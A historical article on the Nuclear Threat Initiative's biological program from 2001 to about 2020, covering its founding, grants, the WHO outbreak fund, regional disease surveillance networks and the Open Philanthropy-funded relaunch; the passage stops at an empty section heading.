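# The history of NTI | bio, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biological program, 2001–2026

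## The founding of NTI and its first biological program, 2001–2004

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a non-profit organization in Washington, D.C., that works to reduce the dangers of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, and Sam Nunn, a former US senator from Georgia, launched it in January 2001. NTI has had a biological program since its first year, now run by a division called Global Biological Policy and Programs, or NTI | bio. Over twenty-five years, NTI's biological staff have funded outbreak response, helped to build disease surveillance networks, scored countries on their preparedness and, most recently, worked on safeguards for made-to-order DNA and for artificial intelligence in biology. Most of the written record comes from NTI's own annual reports, press releases and interviews, and it covers what NTI funded more fully than the results.

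Biosecurity means measures, such as locks on freezers, to stop people from stealing or deliberately misusing pathogens, biological knowledge and tools. Biosafety means measures, such as gloves and air filters, to prevent accidental infection or release in biological work. Dual-use research is done for a good purpose, but its results could also cause harm. Disease surveillance is the routine collection and sharing of data that lets health authorities detect outbreaks early.

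### Turner's pledge and Nunn's agenda

NTI began with a television report that alarmed Ted Turner. NTI's *The Legacy of Ted Turner*, a tribute written after his death, identifies it as a *60 Minutes II* segment that he watched in 2000. Charles Curtis, a former US deputy secretary of energy, recalled in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2011) that the segment described how the United States and Russia both still kept large numbers of nuclear weapons ready for prompt launch, some nine years after the Soviet Union broke up. Turner wanted an influential partner, and Curtis suggested Nunn, who had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. According to the Belfer Center's *Turner and Nunn Take on Nuclear Threat*, Nunn and Curtis began leading a study in July 2000 of whether a private organization could make a difference in a field that belongs to governments. They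 concluded that it could if it combined influential voices with projects of its own.

The founders announced NTI at the National Press Club in Washington on 8 January 2001. Nunn became chief executive and, according to NTI's *NTI at 20*, Curtis became the first president. Turner and Nunn did not share a final goal. Turner's *Statement by Ted Turner on the Announcement of the Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2001) called for eliminating all weapons of mass destruction as quickly as possible: "If fewer is better, then zero is best." But he gave Nunn the more limited task of taking practical steps that people could support whatever they thought of abolition. Turner spoke almost entirely about nuclear arms and named biological weapons only once, when he said the new effort must also cover them and chemical weapons.

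Turner pledged $250 million over five years, in AOL stock. The founders planned to spend it on other people's projects and then close NTI. Joan Rohlfing, who ran operations and later became president, told Carnegie that NTI committed about $35 million in grants and contracts in its first year. Then the internet bubble burst. The *Los Angeles Times*' *Ted Turner to Resign AOL Post* put Turner's stake in the merged AOL Time Warner at about $1.9 billion, down from $7.2 billion two years earlier. The pledge fell to a fraction of its original value, and NTI had already paid out much of the money. Curtis recalled that NTI was "basically facing a wind-down" unless it found other donors. Carnegie became one of those donors, granting NTI nearly $4 million between 2004 and 2011. Carnegie's account is friendly to NTI, so it has little reason to exaggerate how close NTI came to closing.

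Spending figures also suggest that NTI was running short of its founder's money while the biological program was developing. VOA's *WHO Receives $500,000 Donation* (2002) reported that NTI had spent almost $37 million in nearly two years, against a planned $50 million a year. On 1 July 2003, according to NTI's *2003 Annual Report*, the organization changed from a private operating foundation to a public charity, a form better suited to raising money from many donors.

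### Why a nuclear organization took on biology

Nunn pushed for the biological program. Margaret Hamburg, the physician who became NTI's first vice president for biological programs in 2001, explained his reasons in an interview for *NTI at 20* (2021). Nunn knew about the scale of the Soviet bioweapons program from his years in Congress and from cooperative threat reduction, the US program he and Senator Richard Lugar had created in 1991 to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. He had flown to Moscow around the time of that year's attempted coup and come home thinking, as he told Carnegie, of "a huge, unregulated storehouse of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons". He also saw that advances in biology might put biological weapons within reach of terrorists, who would not need a state's support or a nuclear reactor.

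Within months Nunn took part in a simulation of such an attack. On 22 and 23 June 2001, he played the President in Dark Winter, an exercise for former senior officials at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, in which terrorists released smallpox in three American states. The Center for Health Security's cast list shows Hamburg as secretary of health and human services. NTI neither organized nor funded the exercise. At a July 2001 hearing, published as the House Committee on Government Reform's *Combating Terrorism* (2002), John Hamre of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute, said his institute had organized it with a Johns Hopkins biodefense center and the research corporation ANSER. The McCormick Tribune Foundation and an Oklahoma City institute for the prevention of terrorism provided the money.

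Nunn later described the exercise to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The players could use only vaccination and isolation, and they had enough vaccine for one American in 23. Nunn, playing the President, refused a demand to vaccinate all 2.3 million military personnel and kept the doses for health workers, police, officials and the troops most at risk. By the sixth simulated day very little vaccine remained, and the players were debating whether to confine whole cities by force. *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, reported that after twelve days the epidemic had reached 16,000 people in 25 states and spread to 15 other countries. These numbers are not a forecast, because they followed from the scenario's assumptions; the health advisers in the game told Nunn to expect a tenfold rise in cases every two to three weeks.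 The shortage of vaccine and the confusion over who decided what were enough to support Nunn's conclusion that public health had become a national security issue and that the country was unprepared.

### Hamburg's argument: public health as security

Hamburg came to NTI from public health rather than arms control. NTI's *Press Release Announcing NTI Officers and Staff* lists her earlier posts as assistant director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, New York City health commissioner for six years, and then assistant secretary for planning and evaluation at the US Department of Health and Human Services. She had watched HIV/AIDS spread during her medical training, which made her keenly aware of how vulnerable people still were to new infections. The 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, while she was commissioner, made domestic terrorism real to her. New York began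 to prepare for bioterrorism, and in the National Library of Medicine's *Dr. Margaret A. Hamburg* she recalled that her department saw it as "the extreme end of the spectrum of infectious disease threats".

Hamburg's argument starts from how a biological attack would be discovered. A bombing has an obvious time and place, but after a covert release of a pathogen, NTI's *2004 Annual Report* explains, days or weeks may pass before victims begin to appear in doctors' offices and emergency rooms. Clinicians and laboratory staff would therefore encounter the attack before soldiers or police did. At that point they could not tell whether the outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. For the most part this would not matter, because in every case they would need to notice the unusual cases, identify the microbe, trace its source, treat the sick and stop the spread. A country that improves its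 ability to do this work for ordinary disease therefore also improves its defenses against attack, and the money is well spent even if no attack comes. Hamburg also thought that hostile neighbors might learn to trust one another by working on disease together, which was the reasoning behind a Middle East surveillance network that NTI supported.

Representative Christopher Shays, who chaired the House hearing on Dark Winter, also called public health capabilities "dual use" in his opening remarks, because they protect against both a smallpox attack and an influenza epidemic. But preparing for an attack and preparing for a natural epidemic overlap only in part. Nunn told the Senate that the right response depends on the agent, since vaccination and isolation, the only defenses against smallpox, would be irrelevant after an anthrax attack, when patients would need antibiotics at once. A deliberate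 release also calls for a criminal investigation. Better surveillance helps only once people are falling ill and does not stop anyone from obtaining a pathogen to use as a weapon. Hamburg accepted this limit and kept part of the program's resources for prevention.

Few people wanted to hear warnings of biological attacks before the autumn of 2001. According to *Ways of Killing* (Block, 2002), Hamburg said people often called her a crackpot when she gave them. In the weeks after September 11, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American newsrooms and Senate offices, and five people died. Dark Winter had alarmed hardly anyone in June, but it now drew attention. Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes and asked for a briefing, according to Pitt Med. In an interview for NTI's *NTI at 20* (2021), Nunn said that September 11 gave the organization "real impetus", although his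 example was nuclear material.

The anthrax letters made bioterrorism believable, but they gave less support to the other half of Hamburg's case, that natural disease is also a security problem. SARS, a new respiratory disease that spread from China to other countries in 2003, gave that argument much stronger support. In the opening letter of the 2003 report, Turner and Nunn cited SARS as a demonstration of what biological threats could do and why the response had to be global. This interpretation favored NTI's own case, but the epidemic also put one of its projects to practical use within months.

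### The five areas and the grants of 2003

By 2003 NTI had sorted its biological work into five areas:

- biosecurity and standards for responsible research;
- scientific cooperation with the former Soviet Union;
- disease surveillance, early detection and rapid response;
- partnerships that brought health, agriculture and science together with intelligence and law enforcement;
- preparedness for bioterrorism and its consequences.

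The table gives all 22 biological grants that NTI listed as approved or ongoing in fiscal year 2003. The years come from the 2004 report, which omits two of the grants.

| Area | Purpose | Recipient | Amount | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research standards | Self-governance by bioscientists | Center for Biosecurity, University of Pittsburgh Medical Center | $1,750,000 | 2002–2005 |
| | Standards body for the biotechnology industry | International Institute for Strategic Studies; Chemical and Biological Arms Control Institute | $1,640,291 | 2001–2004 |
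| | Study of oversight of biotechnology research | US National Academy of Sciences | $445,970 | 2002–2004 |
| | Industry advice on bioweapons monitoring | Center for Strategic and International Studies | $310,720 | 2002–2005 |
| Former Soviet Union | Western drug companies as research partners | Center for Strategic and International Studies | $762,965 | 2002–2005 |
| | Assessment of the anti-plague system | Kazakh plague institute; Monterey Institute | $750,000 | 2002–2004 |
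| | Brucellosis vaccine | Veterinary institute, Kazan; International Science and Technology Center | $550,000 | 2003–2005 |
| | Hepatitis reference laboratory | VECTOR, Novosibirsk | $350,000 | 2003–2005 |
| | Hepatitis vaccine feasibility study | VECTOR; High Technology Foundation | $250,000 | 2003–2005 |
| | Long-term plan for Russian biology | US National Academy of Sciences | $200,000 | 2002–2004 |
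| | Conference places for 20 scientists | Gordon Research Conferences | $80,000 | 2001–2005 |
| Surveillance | Middle East cooperation | Search for Common Ground | $555,000 | 2002–2004 |
| | Field epidemiology training in India | CDC Foundation | $350,000 | 2002–2005 |
| | New languages for an outbreak alert system | Health Canada | $350,000 | 2003–2004 |
| | Russian-language outbreak reporting | International Society for Infectious Diseases | $65,000 | 2003–2004 |
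| Partnerships | Fellowships in global security | American Association for the Advancement of Science | $1,261,763 | 2001–2007 |
| | Forum on biological and agricultural terrorism | ANSER | $500,000 | 2002–2004 |
| Preparedness | Protection of the food system | University of Minnesota | $500,000 | 2002–2004 |
| | Tracking of US government biodefense work | Chemical and Biological Arms Control Institute | $389,716 | not given |
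| | Exercises and training in the state of Georgia | RAND; State of Georgia; Emory University | $287,500 | 2004–2005 |
| | Scorecard for communities | Milne & Associates | $84,000 | 2003–2004 |
| | International food-terrorism standards | Center for Science in the Public Interest | $73,000 | not given |

The biological grants total $11.5 million. The 23 nuclear grants in the same report total $20.1 million, counting each "up to" amount at its maximum, so biology received a little over a third of the two programs' combined commitments. These totals do not represent a single year's spending, since the science fellowships ran from 2001 to 2007 and one nuclear grant was for up to $5 million for work at a single reactor near Belgrade.

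Within biology, the largest share, $4.1 million, went to research standards. Surveillance, which would dominate the following decade, received the smallest, $1.3 million, although the list leaves out NTI's gift to the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2002. Surveillance projects could be cheap because they added to existing systems. Canada's health department, for example, had built the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, which searched news media and websites around the clock for hints of outbreaks, mostly in English. For $350,000, NTI helped to add Russian, Spanish, Arabic, French and Chinese. NTI reported in 2003 that the network had been first to identify more than half of the outbreaks that WHO formally investigated. A year later, without explaining the difference, it put the share of verified outbreaks at nearly 40 percent.

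### The WHO-NTI outbreak fund

In early December 2002 Nunn and Gro Harlem Brundtland, then head of WHO, announced a $500,000 fund for emergency outbreak response. Until then, according to NTI's *WHO & NTI Establish Global Emergency Outbreak Response Fund*, WHO had no contingency money for an international health emergency. When an outbreak began, its staff had to ask donors for pledges and wait until those were firm before paying for teams, drugs and vaccine. UN News' *UN and Nuclear Threat Initiative set up $500,000 fund to respond* also described the fund as the first of its kind.

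A revolving fund lets WHO send experts immediately, then replenish the money with donations from governments and charities. The aim was to have a team on the ground within 24 hours of detecting an outbreak. Half a million dollars was small compared with the cost of WHO's outbreak investigations, which VOA put at between a few million and $10 million a year, but it was valuable because it was available on the first day. The fund also depended entirely on other donors, as Nunn and Brundtland both acknowledged when they asked governments to contribute.

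SARS came within months. NTI reported that the fund helped WHO send teams to Vietnam and China, set up working groups on clinical questions, and arrange laboratory collaboration and field logistics. WHO also used it to send a team to an Ebola outbreak in the Republic of Congo and to buy yellow fever vaccine for Senegal. NTI stated in 2003 that the fund had attracted "millions of dollars" in contributions and other donations, and in 2004 that governments and private philanthropies had continually replenished it. Hamburg said in 2021 that it had grown and "turned over many, many times". NTI named no donors and gave no exact sums in these accounts. WHO had a real gap in its finances and began using the fund quickly, but the evidence for how much new money the fund brought in comes only from NTI.

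### Work for former Soviet weapons scientists

Seven of the 2003 grants, worth $2.9 million, dealt with the people and institutes left behind by the Soviet bioweapons program. The reasoning came from cooperative threat reduction. A bioweapons scientist who has lost both salary and purpose might sell their knowledge to a hostile state or a terrorist group. A paid job in medicine or public health makes that less tempting, and foreign colleagues who visit regularly can see what the laboratory is doing.

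NTI funded several projects of this kind at once. At VECTOR, a large virology center in Novosibirsk, it paid for a study of whether a new plant could make hepatitis A and B vaccines commercially, with a preliminary business plan to show investors. NTI made a second grant there to turn former biodefense scientists into a regional public health service, with a reference laboratory for diagnosing hepatitis, a training program and surveillance sites. In Kazan, working with the US State Department, NTI supported former weapons scientists who were developing a vaccine against brucellosis, a disease of livestock and wild animals. The smallest grant paid for 20 scientists to attend leading research conferences, at $4,000 each.

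The anti-plague grant covered buildings and pathogens as well as people. The Soviet anti-plague system was a network of institutes that monitored plague and other dangerous infections, and so kept collections of the pathogens that cause them. Researchers from Kazakhstan and the Monterey Institute in California examined how secure these collections were, particularly at the institutes in Uzbekistan, Kazakhstan and Georgia, and whether the network could be used for wider disease surveillance.

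It is hard to establish how well the projects worked. In its 2003 and 2004 reports, NTI described the purpose of each project but did not say how many scientists found lasting work, or record a factory built or a vaccine licensed. Several grants still had a year to run. The sums were also modest for the task, and a feasibility study with a business plan would not by itself create jobs.

### The National Academies report on dual-use research

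NTI spent $445,970 on the project that most clearly influenced US policy, a National Research Council study that it funded with the Sloan Foundation. The Council is the working arm of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. The resulting report was *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism: Confronting the Dual-Use Dilemma*. The dilemma is that the methods and materials used to produce vaccines and treatments can also help someone make a weapon, so a ban on dangerous knowledge would also block much useful medicine.

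The committee picked out a small class of experiments for review before they begin. It named seven "experiments of concern", which would show how to make a vaccine ineffective; make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs; make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent; make a pathogen spread more easily; change the range of hosts it can infect; help it escape diagnosis or detection; or enable its use as a weapon. Because the categories describe what an experiment could achieve, whatever the organism, reviewers should catch work that makes a harmless microbe dangerous, which they would miss if they used a list of forbidden germs. However, they must judge an experiment's result before it has been carried out.

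NTI's annual reports credit the report with the US Department of Health and Human Services' decision to lead a government-wide effort on research open to misuse. The effort included a new advisory body, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which was to advise on how to keep the results of federally funded biology from being used against public health or national security. In *NTI at 25*, published in September 2026, the present head of NTI | bio wrote that the seven categories had shaped US oversight of dual-use research and that federal policies still address the same basic question of what a project's result could make possible. The new board is solid evidence of the report's influence. Credit for that influence belongs first to the committee that wrote the report, though NTI chose a good question early and funded the work with Sloan.

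## Regional disease surveillance and the Global Health and Security Initiative, 2004–2016

In 2004 NTI reduced its five areas of biological work to two: preventing the misuse of research, and strengthening disease surveillance and rapid response. It also renamed the program the Global Health and Security Initiative (GHSI), and used the new name in its annual report for that year. Hamburg was the vice president in charge. GHSI had its own website but was part of NTI. Its staff worked for NTI, and when NTI announced a grant from the Google Foundation, it described GHSI as developing and carrying out NTI's biological programs.

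Hamburg soon stepped back from running the program. NTI's *2005 Annual Report* lists Mark Smolinski, a physician and epidemiologist, as director and Hamburg as senior scientist, an advisory post. Terence Taylor had taken over as director by the time of the Google grant, which paid for work in 2008 and 2009. The program kept moving toward public health under Taylor, although he was a former British army officer and non-proliferation specialist whose background was closer to NTI's arms control work than that of the two physicians before him.

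### How surveillance came to dominate

Surveillance had received only $1.3 million in the 2003 list. The 22 biological projects in NTI's *2008 Annual Report* (2009) total $11.8 million, almost the same as five years earlier, but $8.5 million of that is for surveillance. The two surveillance figures are not exactly comparable, because by 2008 NTI also counted the WHO outbreak fund and some Russian projects as surveillance. Regional networks alone, however, account for $6.5 million, more than half of the total.

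| Network project in the 2008 list | Amount | Years | Outside funders named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mekong Basin: laboratories and training | $2,500,000 | 2008–2009 | Google.org |
| Middle East consortium | $2,204,000 | 2002–2009 | World Bank, Gates Foundation, UK Foreign Office |
| Mekong Basin: influenza exercises | $610,000 | 2006–2008 | none |
| Southern African center | $500,000 | 2008–2009 | Google.org |
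| South Asian network | up to $275,000 | 2005–2008 | none |
| Links between networks | $250,000 | 2008–2010 | Rockefeller Foundation |
| Meeting of networks in Bellagio, Italy | up to $120,000 | 2007–2008 | Rockefeller Foundation |
| Mekong teams sent to Myanmar | $30,000 | 2008 | none |

NTI supported regional networks because infections cross borders and the world had no comprehensive surveillance system. It called regional cooperation "an interim solution". A health ministry that hears promptly of an outbreak in a neighboring country can warn its hospitals before the first patients arrive. SARS and then avian influenza made the need more urgent. WHO's new International Health Regulations required countries to improve their ability to detect, assess and report outbreaks, and GHSI helped its partners do so.

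Money probably mattered as well. Google.org and the Rockefeller Foundation supported projects that accounted for $3.4 million of the $6.5 million. NTI had lost much of its founder's pledge, so it benefited from working on a problem that wealthy health donors also wanted to solve.

### The Middle East consortium

The best known of the networks was the Middle East Consortium on Infectious Disease Surveillance (MECIDS), which NTI set up with Search for Common Ground, a conflict-resolution organization. NTI credited contacts made before the network had a formal structure with helping to restart talks between the Israeli and Palestinian health ministries in 2002. It dates the network's launch to 2003 and says officials began working together regularly in 2004. Israel, Jordan and the Palestinian Authority formed the core. Egypt also took part at first, but NTI's *2006 Annual Report* lists only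 the other three as members.

The members started with foodborne and waterborne diseases because a single contaminated product could make people ill on both sides of a border. Each ministry of health named a project leader and a group of laboratories. The members then agreed on common methods for collecting specimens and diagnosing diarrheal illness, which made results comparable across countries. Under the plan, laboratories would report to a national data network, which would send data to a regional network and alert neighboring countries to suspected outbreaks. The members' health workers also trained together to investigate outbreaks. NTI reported that by 2005 the members were routinely sharing their data.

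NTI committed nearly $1.5 million to set up the consortium and sought another $7 million to $8 million from partners for equipment, supplies and initial training. Becton, Dickinson and Company, a medical supplier, agreed to donate three years' worth of laboratory supplies, although in 2005 the laboratories still lacked some of the machines needed to use them. IBM gave software, hardware and training, and helped build a secure web portal through which health agencies could exchange clinical and public health data. The project's listed cost had reached only $2.2 million by 2008, though that figure may leave out the donated goods.

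In 2005 NTI credited the members with an important part in detecting two significant outbreaks, one of salmonella and one of mumps. Mumps is not foodborne, so the officials were evidently using their new contacts for more than the diseases they had first agreed to track. In December 2005 senior health officials from the three members and Egypt met in Istanbul to fit their national pandemic influenza plans into a regional one. According to NTI, the partnership let the members communicate and coordinate quickly when avian influenza first appeared in the region. In August 2008 the members returned to Istanbul to rehearse their response to a human pandemic, after each had held a national exercise.

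These accounts support the conclusion that officials exchanged useful information during real outbreaks. NTI gave no case numbers and did not say how much earlier anyone acted because of the network, so the accounts cannot show how much illness the network prevented.

Hamburg also valued the network as a way to build trust between hostile neighbors, and called it "enormously successful" in the 2021 interview with the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Several facts fit this view. The heads of the Israeli, Jordanian and Palestinian health ministries signed letters promising to continue surveillance of food-borne disease. In January 2007 the consortium became independent, with its own executive board, a business plan and a rotating chairmanship, which a Jordanian held in 2008 and a Palestinian in 2009. Members also kept meeting through armed conflict.

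That is good evidence of durable cooperation but weak evidence of trust, because officials who distrust each other may still exchange laboratory results if both sides need them. Any trust that developed was among a small group of health professionals, and nothing in NTI's accounts shows that it spread to their governments or the public. NTI's 2009 claim that the collaboration had brought "political cooperation" to the region therefore goes beyond its evidence.

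### The Mekong Basin and the attempts to copy the model

NTI helped found the Middle Eastern network, but the Mekong Basin Disease Surveillance network already existed when GHSI became involved in 2005. The Rockefeller Foundation had supported its creation in 1999. Its members were Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, Thailand, Vietnam and the Chinese provinces of Yunnan and Guangxi. GHSI and Rockefeller sponsored national and regional exercises that tested how these countries would respond to an influenza pandemic.

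The Google Foundation's $2.5 million grant, which exceeded NTI's entire listed commitment to the Middle East since 2002, then paid for a much larger effort. According to NTI, GHSI would use the grant to improve laboratory diagnosis, train more staff and strengthen the network's management. In 2008 NTI also joined the Fondation Mérieux, a French health foundation, in awarding scholarships to veterinarians and epidemiologists in Cambodia and Laos. The students could earn a master's degree online from the University of Edinburgh without leaving their jobs, which mattered because both countries had few specialists.

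In May 2008 Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar, leaving refugees in crowded conditions with a high risk of disease. Thai members of the network joined a 32-person medical team that worked with refugees about 46 miles from the hardest-hit area. The team was particularly worried about respiratory infections that could spread to neighboring regions. NTI paid for a small part of the work, providing $30,000 for travel, communications and translators. It suggested that the relief effort might not have happened without the relationships the network had built. That is plausible, but nobody can know what Thailand would have sent without them.

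NTI also tried to reproduce the Middle Eastern model in South Asia, where India and Pakistan were another pair of hostile neighbors. In 2005 it set aside up to $275,000 for a network that would begin with those two countries and Bangladesh, and $50,000 for a surveillance plan in Pakistan. When NTI announced the Google grant, it still wrote only that GHSI "hopes to help build" a South Asian network. Progress was faster in southern Africa, where GHSI used Google's money to support a new center linking medical and veterinary institutions in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Mozambique, South Africa, Tanzania and Zambia.

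### Starting institutions and handing them on

NTI's leaders believed that a small organization could accomplish more by starting projects that others would take over than by running them indefinitely. Governments had most of the money and authority, so NTI funded work it hoped would prompt them to act. It applied this reasoning to the WHO outbreak fund and to the World Institute for Nuclear Security, which it helped establish in Vienna in 2008. MECIDS became independent about four years after its launch.

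Such a separation could be gradual, as it was for the International Council for the Life Sciences (ICLS). ICLS grew out of the project on standards for the biotechnology industry that NTI had funded since 2001. The two policy institutes running that project held meetings in Singapore, Britain and the United States in 2004, and ICLS started work in December 2005. The original plan was for ICLS to monitor the industry's standards and for its members to commit to a code of conduct. By 2008 NTI was describing a milder role, in which ICLS developed and promoted guidelines, good practice and codes of conduct.

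ICLS worked mainly through regional groups. It set up an advisory group for Russia and Central Asia with a Moscow medical academy and an association of 17 Russian laboratories. After a conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2007, another group drafted a framework for biosafety and biosecurity in the Middle East and North Africa. ICLS also brought company executives into governments' discussions of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which has banned biological and toxin weapons since 1975.

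NTI called ICLS independent in 2006, and other donors supported it, including the Sloan and MacArthur foundations and the British and Canadian governments. But NTI was still funding it in 2009, and Taylor was president of ICLS while also running GHSI, so in practice ICLS remained close to its founder. Its effect on safety is difficult to judge because NTI reported the meetings ICLS held and the groups it formed, but not whether laboratories changed their practices.

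The last of these institutions was a network of regional networks. In December 2007, representatives of networks in Africa, the Americas, Europe and the Middle East met in Bellagio to compare their experience. They issued a call for action the next month at a public health conference in Bangkok. In it, they asked governments and foundations for money and technical help and promised to link the regional networks, encourage cooperation between human and animal health services, and help new networks form, especially in Africa and South Asia.

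GHSI then began a project called Connecting Health Organizations for Regional Disease Surveillance, with $250,000 from Rockefeller. It planned working groups and an international conference in early 2010, so that established networks could pass on their methods and technology to new ones. The project evidently grew into CORDS (Connecting Organizations for Regional Disease Surveillance), which became a separate organization.

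### After Hamburg's departure

Hamburg left NTI in 2009 to become commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration, a post she held until early 2015. Laura Holgate, who ran NTI's programs in Russia, and Brooke Anderson, who had led its communications, also joined the Obama administration in 2009. NTI lost a prominent advocate and adviser in Hamburg, but she had not directed the biological program for several years.

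At the end of June 2009, four people on NTI's staff list had GHSI in their titles: Taylor; Louise Gresham, an epidemiologist who had worked on disease surveillance along the US–Mexico border; a grants manager; and a program associate. David Heymann, a former assistant director-general of WHO, joined that year as a special adviser. The program had experienced leaders but depended on grants that were about to end. Of the 22 projects in the 2008 list, 13 were due to finish that year and seven in 2009. Only the project to link the networks and a tuberculosis exchange with North Korea were due to run into 2010. NTI often extended its projects, as it had with MECIDS, so work may have continued past these dates, but GHSI would soon need new money to continue on the same scale.

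When NTI published its annual report for 2013 and 2014, it still described its work as reducing both nuclear and biological threats. But the passage it quoted from Turner and Nunn's letter covered only nuclear issues: progress at a nuclear security summit in the Netherlands, and the damage that events in Ukraine had done to cooperation with Russia. A single passage is weak evidence of NTI's priorities, and it doesn't show how much NTI was spending on biology.

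The Ebola epidemic that spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone in 2014 renewed governments' interest in disease surveillance. The United States put $1 billion into the Global Health Security Agenda, an international effort to help countries prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and the G7 countries then promised to assist 76 countries and regions. NTI worked with other non-governmental supporters of the agenda through the Global Health Security Agenda Consortium. Beth Cameron, who had worked on the Ebola response at the White House and came to NTI in 2017, told NTI's Mimi Hall that NTI was a founding partner of the consortium and would continue that work and its support for CORDS. With governments now paying for surveillance on this scale, NTI could add little by funding laboratories and training, but it could still help by drawing attention to the countries that remained unprepared.

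## The relaunch as Global Biological Policy and Programs, 2017–2020

NTI's new biological program began with a plan for a Global Health Security (GHS) Index, a public rating of every country's capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. In February 2017 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, awarded NTI $476,859 for the planning. The Robertson Foundation, set up by the investor Julian Robertson and his family, added a second grant. NTI modeled the index on its own Nuclear Security Index, which rates how well countries protect nuclear materials.

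### The new division

In March 2017, the month it announced the index project, NTI named Elizabeth (Beth) Cameron senior director for global biological policy and programs. Her title is the earliest known use of the division's current name. Cameron had trained as a cancer researcher before working on weapons threats at the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House. At the Defense Department she directed the office for cooperative threat reduction, the program Nunn had helped create, and at the White House she helped develop the Global Health Security Agenda. She therefore had experience in both arms control, the field NTI came from, and public health, which its biological program had turned to.

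NTI also changed its chief executive that year. According to NTI's *Ernest J. Moniz Named New CEO of Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2017), Moniz, a physicist and President Obama's former energy secretary, was to succeed Nunn on 1 June, and Nunn was to stay on as co-chairman. In October Open Philanthropy awarded the biological program $6 million over three years. When NTI announced the grant, it described Cameron as the "newly named" vice president and Hamburg as a newly elected board member. It also announced $250,000 from the Gates Foundation for the index.

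The name Global Biological Policy and Programs first appeared in Cameron's job title, and NTI seems never to have announced the founding of a new division. NTI's *2017 Annual Report* lists $1,124,128 of spending on Global Biological Policy and Programs, or 7.5 percent of NTI's total. The earliest known use of the short form, "NTI | bio", dates from June 2018, when NTI launched an advisory group for its "recently expanded" program. Hamburg chaired the group, whose members included the director of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) and a co-founder of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

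### From outbreaks to catastrophes

The expanded program gave new prominence to global catastrophic biological risk, the risk of a natural, accidental or deliberate biological event severe enough to do lasting damage worldwide. *Nuclear Threat Initiative's Global Biological Policy and Programs*, a recommendation for donors written by Founders Pledge during the COVID-19 pandemic, notes that the Black Death killed 30 to 50 percent of Europe's population. It calls COVID-19 "relatively mild" compared with the worst pandemics in history. Founders Pledge feared that cheaper biotechnology would make such catastrophes more likely by allowing more people to alter pathogens.

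Focusing on the worst cases changes which projects look valuable. A regional network that catches salmonella early helps people every year but would do little to stop someone from engineering a new virus. To lower that risk, NTI had to work with the scientists and companies whose tools could produce such a virus, and with governments that might want one. It also needed a way to press governments to fix their weaknesses before a disaster, and hoped the index would provide it.

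NTI also kept its older argument. A month after arriving, Cameron told Hall that the capabilities needed against natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks were "virtually the same", which was close to what Hamburg had argued in NTI's first years. Better surveillance remained one purpose of the $6 million grant.

### Open Philanthropy's grants and influence

Open Philanthropy explained its decision in *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support*. It thought NTI was good at making progress with foreign governments on difficult security problems and open to work on catastrophic risks, and it had confidence in Cameron. Its main doubt was whether NTI could hire quickly enough to finish everything it had planned, including biosecurity work in China and international norms for dual-use research. The budget included about $2.1 million for staff, $2.65 million for direct project costs,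 and $750,000 for ideas that NTI had yet to develop.

Larger commitments followed. Open Philanthropy recommended $3,556,773 to create the index, an award that Good Ventures' *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Global Health Security Index* dates to July 2018. It then recommended $1,904,942 for projects to reduce catastrophic risks, including work to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. Good Ventures' *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Projects to Reduce Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* dates that award to November 2018.

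| Awarded | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | $476,859 | not given | Planning the index |
| October 2017 | $6,000,000 | three years | Support for the whole biological program |
| July 2018 | $3,556,773 | two years | Creating the index |
| November 2018 | $1,904,942 | three years | Catastrophic biological risks |
| February 2020 | $8,000,000 | three years | Support for the whole biological program |
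| May 2020 | $500,000 | not given | COVID-19 work |

The six awards total $20.4 million, but the true figure may be about $1 million lower. Open Philanthropy lists the February 2020 grant as $8 million and Good Ventures lists it as $7,000,045, and both say the amount changed twice after the award. Even the lower total, which one funder committed in under four years, is far more than the $11.8 million that NTI listed for all 22 of its biological projects in 2008. Open Philanthropy had judged in 2017 that NTI was unlikely to find substantial general support for biosecurity elsewhere.

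Jaime Yassif joined NTI from Open Philanthropy, where, as program officer for biosecurity, she had investigated both the $6 million grant and the July 2018 grant for the index. When the November 2018 grant was made, NTI announced that she would join as a senior fellow to carry out the projects it funded. A different officer, Claire Zabel, had investigated the November grant.

These facts could mean that Open Philanthropy redirected the program toward its own interests. The index started with Open Philanthropy's money, before NTI had announced Cameron's appointment. NTI's announcement of the $6 million grant listed catastrophic biological risks first among its uses, and a former Open Philanthropy officer then ran projects on those risks. Open Philanthropy was also paying for similar work elsewhere. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *2017 Annual Report* (2023) records a $16 million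 grant to the center at the beginning of 2017 and presents it as part of the funder's support for work on catastrophic biological risks.

But most of the aims predated the grant money. NTI had paid for work on research standards and dual-use research since its first years. Cameron described her plans for the index and for emerging biotechnology six months before the $6 million award. Open Philanthropy did not expect NTI to focus on catastrophes as much as Open Philanthropy did, and anticipated only "a moderate level of engagement" with the idea during the grant. Most likely, NTI already wanted to work on most of these subjects, and Open Philanthropy's money made much more of the work possible. Open Philanthropy probably had the most influence over the catastrophic-risk projects of 2018, which it funded with a separate grant.

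### Safeguards for biotechnology and work with governments

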